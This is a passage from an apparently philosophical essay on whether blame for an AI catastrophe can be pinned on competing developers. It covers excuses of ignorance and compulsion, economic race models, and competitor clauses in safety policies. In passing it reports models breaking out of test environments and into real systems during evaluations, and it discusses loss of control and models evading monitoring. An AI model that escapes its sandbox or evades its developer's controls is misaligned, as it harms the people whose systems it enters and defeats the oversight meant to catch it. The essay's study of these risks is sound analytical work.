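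AI developers have made this standard easier to apply by publishing their own warnings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a risk, and its definition covers a model that evades its developer's controls, or that acts on its own in ways that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did the same. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to develop the next generation of models with little real human supervision. The employees' statement of July 2026 described the pressure on each company not to slow down. The developers have therefore acknowledged both the danger and the incentive to rush. An executive who later claimed that nobody could have expected hurried work to end in a loss of control would be in much the same position as the oil executive.

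Whether the developers foresaw a kind of mistake depends on how broadly we describe it. They foresaw every possible disaster if the kind is "something goes badly wrong with AI", but none if it is "this model exploits this flaw in this server". A fair description is specific enough for a company to know what precautions to take. "A model breaks out of its test environment" meets this standard, because a company would know to strengthen isolation and monitor more closely.

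Ignorance was a better excuse before the breach at Hugging Face than it is now. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. Whether that was a sensible use of limited resources or negligence depends on what OpenAI's staff had reason to expect at the time. The company has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. A rival that left the same gap today would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

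After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, too, had not known about breaches that had already happened, and it is fair to ask whether it should have looked for them sooner.

A developer that warned of a 2% chance of catastrophe may be unable to plead ignorance, even though it did not think a catastrophe was probable. Thompson's standard requires the mistake to be probable, not the disaster that follows from it, and a company under pressure may be quite likely to cut a test short. Thompson also lets the standard of negligence depend on how much the outcome matters to society and how effectively blame would deter people. A small chance of an enormous harm may therefore call for as much care as a large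 chance of a minor one.

Leaders of a company that published no warnings should still have known about the danger, because its rivals' warnings are public. This standard therefore need not punish candour, although silence would leave less evidence of what the leaders knew. If they kept quiet or discouraged their staff from investigating in order to preserve an excuse, their ignorance would be deliberate.

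### "I had no choice"

Aristotle discusses a sea captain who throws the cargo overboard in a storm to stop the ship from sinking. No sensible captain would do this in good weather, but doing it in the storm is still a choice. Thompson thinks that officials who say "I had no choice" are usually in a similar position. They mean that they did not choose the range of options they faced. This does not remove their responsibility, but we need to specify which options were realistically open to them before we praise or blame them. For example, regulators may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend correspondingly more on safety.

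The captain gives up property to save lives, whereas an AI company that cuts its testing to protect its market share puts lives at risk, including those of people who never chose to be involved. Its leaders would be closer to the captain if they gave up some revenue to make a disaster less likely.

Braham and van Hees make the idea of an available option more exact with their avoidance condition. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had a reasonable alternative that made it less likely that their act would be a cause of the outcome. We can apply the condition in steps:

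1. List the options the person had.
2. Remove any that we could not reasonably expect the person to take.
3. For each remaining option, estimate the chance that taking it would make the person a cause of the outcome.
4. Check whether any of these chances is lower than the chance for the option the person chose. If so, the person could have avoided responsibility and did not.

A person can have a reasonable alternative even if taking it would not make the outcome less likely. If a soldier in a firing squad can refuse to shoot without serious punishment, he has a reasonable way to avoid being a cause of the death, even though the other soldiers will kill the prisoner anyway. But if an officer would shoot him for refusing, we may decide that refusing was too much to ask and excuse him.

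Suppose a company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it releases a model now, a 2% chance if it tests the model for three more months, and no chance if it abandons the model. Even if its leaders persuade us that abandoning the model was unreasonable, they would still be responsible if three more months of testing was reasonable, because testing would have reduced the chance that their model would cause a catastrophe. Compulsion excuses them only if every safer option was unreasonable.

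### Options between racing and stopping

Developers have several options short of giving up. The table lists some of them, with the main drawback of each and evidence that companies can choose that option.

| Option | How it could reduce the company's own risk | Main cost | Evidence that it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to selected partners first | Fewer people can misuse the model, and faults may appear sooner | Later revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026 |
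| Test for longer | Staff have more time to find and fix faults | Customers may move to a rival | OpenAI put smaller test runs before its largest planned one |
| Monitor models more closely | Staff can stop a dangerous run early | Computing power | OpenAI extended its monitoring in 2026 |
| Pause some training | The paused work creates no new risk | Slower research | OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks |
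| Disclose incidents and test results | Outsiders may spot a problem the company missed | Embarrassment and lost secrets | OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed breaches |
| Share safety work with rivals | Each company can use the others' methods | Staff time, and legal advice on antitrust | Companies have tested one another's models |

Competition makes most of these options more burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But a greater burden does not by itself make an option unreasonable. We have to compare the burden with the harm the option could prevent and with what the company could bear. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a substantial burden, but a well-funded rival could hardly call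 it ruinous after OpenAI has agreed to bear it.

The avoidance condition does not clearly cover a failure to disclose. If company A publishes a warning about a fault it has already fixed, it makes B's and C's models safer without changing the chance that its own model will cause a disaster. Although disclosing could do a great deal of good, A's failure to do so might not count as a missed opportunity to avoid being a cause. The failure could still be wrong, because A may have a forward-looking duty to warn people. Some kinds of disclosure are also unreasonable, such as publishing working instructions for an attack, which could cause the harm the company wanted to prevent.

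### When competition favours speed over safety

Economists have tried to work out when competition leaves a company little room to be careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm, which lowers its chance of being first.

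If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Because total resources stay fixed, this result applies better to a merger than to a company closing down.

In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose that the first firm to build AGI gains 10 if all goes well, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100.

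- If a firm wins the race, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.
- If a rival wins and runs the same risk, the firm can expect −0.1 × 100 = −10.
- If nobody builds AGI, every firm gets 0.

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that is sure a rival will build it would rather win the race and lose 1 than lose 10 when the rival wins. In a Harris School of Public Policy (2026) article about the research, Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may be why some company leaders warn about AI in public while spending billions of dollars on it.

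Each firm in the model still decides how much to spend on safety, so the result does not prove that competition compels the firms. According to the Harris School, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A company that uses the model to excuse racing should therefore be able to explain why it could not make such a commitment, or why its rivals would not have believed it.

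The model also complicates the idea that poorer companies have a better excuse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical number of firms. The Harris School explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. A well-funded developer in a small industry therefore has less reason to claim that it could not afford to be careful.

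In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch and respond to each other over time, and each can speed up, slow down or pause whenever it likes. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

We can see roughly how much risk the firms would tolerate by comparing two futures that start with the firms level with each other and with safety research. Suppose their profits would grow at a rate *k* if both raced, and that safety research moves at a fraction *g* of their top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at *gk* and there is no risk. If both race, they face a risk that is equivalent to a constant hazard of *λ* per year. With a discount rate of *r*, the two futures are worth

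- pacing: 1/(*r* − *gk*)
- racing: 1/(*r* − *k* + *λ*)

for each unit of current profit. Pacing is worth at least as much when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)*k*. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the threshold is 5% a year. Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore prefer racing together to pacing together even at a 4% annual risk of disaster. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took that into account.

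A firm also has to consider whether it could gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

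These results weaken the excuse of compulsion for a company that publicly describes the danger as grave. If the danger is high, the model does not support the claim that competition forces a self-interested firm to race. If it is moderate, the firms may be racing only because each expects the other to. The excuse is stronger when the danger is low, but then the company also has less danger to excuse. The results might differ with more than two firms or if safety research stalled.

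Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A company that fears its rivals are hiding progress therefore has some excuse for not slowing down. It has less excuse for hiding its own progress, since that gives its rivals the same fear.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

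Several developers account for competitive pressure in their safety policies, which set out the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models become more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a policy by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing risk.

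Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival that was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

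Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
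- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts to reduce risk.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dating from April 2025, lets the company "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra*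 shows that it still used the framework to classify the Astra model on 1 September.

OpenAI needs strong evidence about a rival before it may relax its safeguards, while Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before its promise to delay takes effect. Companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models, so uncertainty tends to keep OpenAI's safeguards in place and leave Anthropic free to continue.

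Other developers tie their policies to the rest of the industry in different ways. Google DeepMind writes in its September 2025 policy that its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". Meta's February 2025 policy uses a but-for test, under which a model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a strict reading, if Meta's model and a rival's would each be enough to help someone carry out an attack, neither would count as critical.

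Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI argues more narrowly that if a rival has already released a dangerous system, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk.

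Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk much. Each of these is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was not sure whether the model had crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and it knows far less about its rivals' models.

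Relaxing safeguards can also add to the total risk even if the company is right about its rival. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second, independent model with the same risk raises the chance of at least one escape to about 2%. A terrorist may not know that an obscure model would help, and may succeed only when a famous company relaxes its safeguards. Each company may call its own increase in risk negligible, but several such increases may add up to a total that none of them would have accepted at the start. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

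Writing such clauses down has some value. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the policy. The company must also describe what it knows about competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. An inquiry could check these records, but it could learn little from an executive's vague recollection of being under pressure.

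Clauses that reserve a developer's right to relax its safeguards add little to the excuse of competitive pressure. A company cannot make a safer option unreasonable by announcing in advance that it might not take it. The clauses may even make developers more likely to need the excuse, because a developer that sees its rivals reserve this right has more reason to expect them to use it.

### Whether the companies could just stop

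The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes more of Sinofsky's objection to the July statement, which begins "It is their company." Nobody is physically forcing chief executives to continue, and a board can vote to close a laboratory, so in that sense the companies could certainly stop. But the avoidance condition also depends on whether it was reasonable to expect them to stop, which Sinofsky's remark does not address.

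OpenAI's response after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence of what a developer can do. According to its account of 18 August, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems for any work that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted service fairly quickly and then checked each project separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research projects that had not met its new security standards.

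Besides the breach, OpenAI paused because it determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The pause is therefore also some evidence that a company can make a commitment in advance and keep it when doing so is costly. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

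The episode shows that competition does not make every interruption impossible, but it is weaker evidence that a company could stop for good. OpenAI paused only some of its work for a short time, and a customer willing to wait two weeks might not wait two years. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the position of OpenAI and Anthropic in August as "neither is stopping".

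When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. More encouragingly, Fortune (2026) reported training pauses at both companies two weeks later. It described them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. This is roughly how the Chicago researchers expect rivals to respond to a credible show of caution. But the summer's incidents alarmed the whole industry, so Anthropic might have paused even if OpenAI had not.

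How much we can reasonably ask of a company depends on what its leaders believe. If they think there is a serious chance that their work will kill many people, losing their business is a small sacrifice to avoid it. If they think their departure would leave the field to more dangerous rivals, they may have a good reason to stay, but that reason is a justification rather than an excuse. People who plead compulsion admit they did something regrettable and ask not to be blamed, while people who offer a justification claim they chose rightly. A company that says both that it had no choice and that staying in the race was best for the world should expect to be asked which defence it is relying on.

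### Whether a company can plead pressure it chose

Aristotle's captain did not cause the storm. If he had heard a storm warning and left port anyway to beat another ship to market, throwing the cargo overboard might still be the right thing to do once the storm hit, but he would be to blame for having to do it. Similarly, a company that chose to enter a race, knowing the pressure it would face, seems unable to use that pressure as an excuse.

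The argument depends on what the company could have foreseen when it entered the field. Askell and colleagues described the competitive pressure on AI developers in 2019, while they were at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021, so they could hardly have been surprised by that pressure. Google's researchers had been working on AI for years before anything like the current competition existed, so it was harder for them to predict.

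Companies also add to the pressure on themselves after entry, when they promise investors rapid growth or sign contracts that only a faster model can fulfil. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. New shareholders may make it harder for either company to slow down later, and its leaders know this now. They could reduce this risk by telling investors before the sale that the company may delay products for safety.

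The captain might answer that he sailed into the storm to rescue people. Some developers similarly argue that a careful company has to be at the frontier to influence how others behave there. If that was a good reason to enter, the company did no wrong by entering, and it may cite the pressure that followed as an excuse, like anyone else. But the excuse covers only what that purpose required, so a company that entered to improve safety has little excuse for cutting its tests to win a larger share of the market.

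The argument also applies differently to people within the same company. The founders chose to enter the race, but an engineer who joined last year may reasonably say that the company's position was already fixed.

### The same excuses inside a company

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands into computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and described several levels at which it occurs. Designers, programmers, managers and sales staff within an organisation all contribute to a product. A large system consists of modules that different teams wrote, sometimes years apart, and no one may understand the whole. Software also has to work with hardware, so it can be hard to tell which one failed. Nissenbaum, Cooper and colleagues updated this account in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, noting that machine-learning developers often rely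 on datasets, software tools and trained models that other people made.

These levels tend to separate knowledge from power. An engineer who notices strange behaviour in one component may have no say over the release date, and the executive who sets that date may see only a summary. The table compares five people who might have contributed to a dangerous release.

| Person | What they could know | Options they have | How well the excuses work |
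|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Test results, internal warnings and the commercial plan | Delay the release, pay for more testing, seek an agreement with rivals | Ignorance and compulsion are both weak |
| Board member | What managers report, and whatever the board asks for | Demand an outside review, refuse approval, replace the chief executive | Ignorance may work if managers hid the facts, but not if nobody asked |
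| Safety researcher | The detailed evidence of danger | Report it, refuse to endorse the release, resign, warn outsiders | Ignorance is weak, but compulsion may work if managers ignored a clear warning |
| Engineer | One part of the system, and the public warnings | Raise concerns, refuse dangerous tasks, change teams | Ignorance may work for faults elsewhere, but not for faults they noticed |
| Investor | Public warnings and what the company discloses | Set safety conditions, vote, decline to invest | Both are weak for a large early investor and stronger for a small shareholder |

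A company's own rules can change these answers. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so neither could later say that the decision belonged to someone else. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These rules give employees better options but also make their silence harder to excuse. An employee who read an alarming report and knew of a safe way to object has a weaker excuse for staying silent than one who would have lost their job for objecting.

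OpenAI's new monitoring system gives similar power to people much lower in the hierarchy. It alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A researcher on duty who let a suspicious run continue could not use the excuse that only the chief executive had the power to stop it. But the rule protects people only if managers accept the pauses. If managers punished a researcher for interrupting an expensive run that turned out to be harmless, the next researcher would have a better excuse for hesitating, and the managers would share the blame.

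Managers can also affect what a company is able to know. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If executives at any developer disbanded such a team without reassigning its work, and then missed a danger the team would have found, their ignorance would result from their own decision.

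## Whether blame really runs out

Some of the people who contribute to an AI disaster will have good excuses, and others will be to blame. Their faults may look small beside the harm, and an inquiry might even find nobody at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether blame can run out in this way. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nothing can close responsibility gaps in AI, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with them. Other philosophers deny that the gaps exist, and at least one thinks some are worth having.

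### A committee that approves what its members oppose

Pettit's main case for real gaps is a committee of three workers at a firm that its employees own. They have to decide whether the staff should take a pay cut to fund a safety device. The committee votes on three separate questions, and the pay cut goes ahead only if a majority answers yes to each. Braham and van Hees set out the votes like this:

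| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Member's view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules approve it |

Suppose the families of the worst-paid workers complain that the cut is unfair. Each member can truthfully reply that they were against it. Pettit also assumes that no member could have foreseen where the procedure would lead, and concludes that the families can blame only the group. Nobody in the example is lazy or under pressure, so the usual ways of finding a culprit don't help. Pettit worries that if such gaps exist, people could organise themselves to serve their own interests and escape blame for the harm.

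Braham and van Hees reply that the votes of all three members helped to cause the result, since any one of them could have stopped the pay cut by changing a single yes to a no. All three are responsible if we could reasonably expect them to vote tactically, against what they believed. Otherwise, Pettit is right. *Voids or Fragmentation* calls this a normative void, because it arises only if a moral rule forbids tactical voting. Braham and van Hees think such voting is reasonable in Pettit's case, but their earlier paper is more hesitant about committees of experts, whose job is to give an honest opinion on the facts.

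The members may also be at fault for errors of judgement. Braham and van Hees mention an argument by the philosopher Frank Hindriks that we can hold people to account for such errors because they could always have voted for the truth. If the pay cut was a mistake by the committee's own criteria, the correct answer to at least one question was no, and the two members who answered yes to it were wrong. A responsibility gap remains only if their error was excusable.

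A committee at an AI company could vote in the same pattern on whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, whether its safeguards work and whether monitoring would catch a failure. The company would want its experts to answer honestly, but they could also tell one another beforehand that they all opposed the release. If they knew they all opposed it and kept quiet, they could hardly use the voting rule as an excuse.

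### Two friends who fail to meet

Braham and van Hees also describe a gap that doesn't involve voting. Two friends have an appointment but forgot to discuss where to meet. Each could go to Grand Central Station or Café Central, without knowing which the other will choose, and either choice has a 50% chance of being wrong. They go to different places. Each is responsible for going where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because the alternative was just as likely to fail.

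Some failures of coordination are more serious than a missed appointment. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles's account of sharecropping in India, which has the structure of a "stag hunt". In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates risks being the only one. Bowles argues that this coordination problem is one source of poverty.

However, the friends may not be entirely blameless. They could have agreed on a place when they made the appointment. If it was careless to forget, each is slightly to blame for what followed, even though neither had a better option on the day. We may therefore find a gap in blame only because we didn't consider earlier choices.

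Braham and van Hees once argued that responsibility voids are unlikely in committees because the conditions for them are so restrictive. One kind, which they call an epistemic void, requires each person to rule out what actually happens because of a false but justified belief. They considered these conditions too peculiar to worry about, but they now accept that their arguments are "not very convincing" outside committees. Rival developers do not set the pace of AI by committee vote, so we can infer little about voids among developers from their rarity in committees.

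### Harm that exceeds the faults

Thompson argues that a gap can remain even when many people are at fault. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, we may blame everyone who made mistakes as much as they deserve, but Thompson thinks the enormity of the outcome will still exceed the sum of what they did. The people who directly caused the harm may be no more culpable than their superiors, whose errors look minor beside the damage. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports that philosophers have discussed the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash in similar terms. Some individuals were responsible in each case, but leading theories do not assign them enough responsibility to cover all the harm.

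This argument works only if the amount of blame should match the amount of harm, which is doubtful. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, but a child steps out in front of only one of them and is killed. Philosophers call this moral luck. We might disagree about whether the unlucky driver deserves more blame, but nobody would look for a second culprit to make up the difference between a moment's carelessness and a child's death.

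Imagining one person in everyone's place can also help us tell luck from a gap in responsibility. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault and ten engineers are each due to run one test. Each test has a 50% chance of finding the fault, independently of the others.

- If all ten run their tests, the chance that the fault gets through is about 0.1%.
- If one engineer skips a test and the other nine run theirs, the chance is about 0.2%.
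- If all ten skip their tests, the fault is certain to get through.

If all ten engineers run their tests and the fault gets through anyway, one person who had run all ten would have been just as unlucky. The harm may be enormous, but dividing the work has not removed any blame. If all ten skip their tests because each expects the other nine to do theirs, each has knowingly added only about one in a thousand to the risk, whereas one person who skipped all ten would have been reckless. Dividing the work has made one serious failing look like ten small ones, so there may be a real gap in blame, but only if each engineer's trust in the others was reasonable. An engineer who knew that colleagues were skipping tests could not reasonably rely on them.

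Much of the excess harm in an AI disaster could be due to luck. The same careless mistake might let one model delete a database and another shut down a power grid. Developers have less excuse than the ten engineers for the excess due to divided responsibility, because developers in a race know their rivals are also cutting corners. They hurry because they know this, so they cannot also claim they trusted everyone else to be careful.

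### An abundance of responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, the problem is that too many people are responsible, not too few. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, which involves explaining and justifying one's conduct to those with a right to ask. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

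The model for this is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them a reply even if they already know that he drove carefully. Kiener defends this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver can no longer protect the child, but he can acknowledge his part in the death and assure the parents that he took their child's safety seriously.

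Many people involved with an AI system are in a position like the driver's. Engineers, testers, executives, regulators and users all have duties to guard against certain harms, and many of them may contribute to an accident. Kiener does not think that adding contributors reduces anyone's responsibility, and quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". For example, two people can each be fully responsible for the same death.

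This argument makes a gap in accountability unlikely, but it does not rule out a gap in blame. The lorry driver owes the parents an answer but is blameless, and a thousand people could likewise be answerable for an AI disaster without any of them deserving blame. Kiener anticipates this objection and replies that a gap requires a need for responsibility as well as its absence, which is why nobody complains of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets. If we had a fair and workable way of making people answer for AI harms, Kiener doubts that we would also need blame, except where an investigation found fault. But blame may still be useful, because a developer that expected only to have to explain itself afterwards might have little reason to slow down.

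Kiener admits that abundance causes its own problem, because we cannot hold everyone answerable and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. This is less of a problem for the AI race than for an ordinary software product, because a small number of executives have unusual influence over the pace. Kiener also suggests that people with more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to ask them first. It would not be arbitrary to start with the chief executives.

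Abundance also helps us distinguish cases where many people are each slightly to blame from cases where nobody is. If an inquiry finds that a thousand people were each slightly careless, there is plenty of blame, although perhaps no one deserves severe punishment. If it finds that nobody was careless, there is no culprit. The public might not see the difference, since nobody goes to prison in either case, but only the second could indicate a gap. Zimmerman's point also means that each of the thousand is only slightly to blame because each did something only slightly wrong, so an executive who did something seriously wrong is no less blameworthy because 999 other people were also at fault.

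### Whether the demand for a culprit makes sense

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap when a machine causes harm but is not a suitable target for blame. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility to a human, that person can answer for what the machine did, so there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a suitable target, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

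*Find the Gap* partly supports this by pointing out that people often have incomplete knowledge and control of what they do, yet we still make sense of holding them responsible. If incomplete control were enough to create a gap, there would be gaps throughout ordinary life. But the paper objects that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies holding one another responsible. Its own answer is that doing so helps people become more responsible.

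*Mele's Digital Zygote* raises a more practical objection to Tigard's suggestion that we could take measures against designers, programmers or users after the event, or improve how we interact with the technology in future. Neural networks are so opaque that it is hard to match measures against designers to the harm their system caused. Repairing a faulty system is sensible, but does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

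Tigard's argument also leaves out the possibility that a group might be a suitable target of blame even though none of its members is. The families who complain about the pay cut are not mistaken if the firm can answer them. Tigard could say that their demand has been met, but then the group is responsible and no individual is, which the 2015 definition calls a gap. The argument works better against the view that an individual must be to blame for every great harm.

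People may want someone to blame whether or not philosophers think they should. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online for their survey about a human or AI pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. After excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey's language, they had 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, the moral responsibility of the pilot and of the general who had sent the pilot to attack a factory.

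People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still gave it an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. Japan was the only country where the AI's rating was not clearly different from the midpoint. In all three countries, people held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average responsibility of the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions, so replacing the human pilot with an AI shifted some blame to the general without noticeably reducing it overall.

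After an AI disaster, then, people might not accept that nobody was to blame. They might blame the company that released the model, or blame the model itself, which could suit the company. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could misdirect blame in this way. But participants judged a deliberate atrocity with two obvious targets for blame, whereas an AI race involves hundreds of staff and several companies that may only have been careless. We therefore cannot infer from the survey how people would divide blame among rivals. All three countries surveyed are rich industrial democracies, and Kneer and Christen call for tests in other cultures and with other scenarios. Even if the results held across many countries, they would show only whom people want to blame, which may differ from who deserves it.

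### Gaps that people create or welcome

Someone can accept that responsibility gaps occur without thinking they are inevitable. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes gaps as "products of mismanaged diffusions of responsibility". Diffusion here means that we could assign responsibility to several people, not just that each feels less responsible. It can lead to a gap if nobody settles who should answer for what, but it can also be an opportunity to share responsibility more fairly.

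Bleher and Braun consider an AI system that scores breast cancer treatments to help doctors choose one. If it gives bad advice, we might blame its developers, the hospital or the doctor who followed the advice. German hospitals already deal with overlapping responsibilities. The head physician is legally responsible for a department, hospital management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can sue the attending doctor personally for malpractice. A hospital could extend these arrangements to cover the AI before anything goes wrong.

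This view explains why some organisations have responsibility gaps and others with just as many people do not. It applies less well to a race between companies. A hospital has managers who can divide up responsibility, and we can blame them if they neglect to. Nobody manages the AI industry as a whole, so we can call its diffusion of responsibility mismanaged only if somebody should have managed it, which brings us back to the duty to organise.

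Danaher thinks that closing a responsibility gap is sometimes a mistake. Some choices are tragic, because whatever we do leaves an important moral claim unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that the other had a claim to treatment. People can persuade themselves that such a choice is not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the distress. Danaher argues that leaving the choice to a machine may be less of a moral and psychological burden than these alternatives, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

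Danaher defends responsibility gaps only when a machine relieves people of a painful decision. AI executives might call their choice tragic, since racing is dangerous and slowing down could let someone worse take the lead. But they still decide how fast to go, and a gap would mainly benefit them and harm people who had no say. The tragic choice might give an executive a good justification for racing, but it would not be a reason for society to stop asking for one.

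### The argument for a gap among AI developers

Suppose a disaster has happened and the developers say that no one company is to blame. The argument that this leaves a gap could go as follows:

1. The race caused the disaster.
2. We can fairly blame the developers together for the disaster.
3. We can blame one developer for it only if that developer had a reasonable option that made it less likely to be a cause.
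4. Competition left no developer with such an option.
5. So we cannot blame any single developer for the disaster.
6. The people inside each company had no better options than the company did.
7. So the developers together are to blame, but no company or person is.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the disaster. If a model escapes because its developer left a training run unmonitored, an inquiry should start with that developer. The race is a cause only if the developer would otherwise have monitored the run, or if the pace of the whole field did harm in some other way. An executive does not establish either condition by mentioning competition.

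Premise 2 is plausible only if the developers failed to organise and organising would probably have prevented the disaster. Premise 3 is Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition. Someone who treats the conditions for blame as reasons, as Davis does, might reject Premise 3 and assign some blame even to a person who had no better option.

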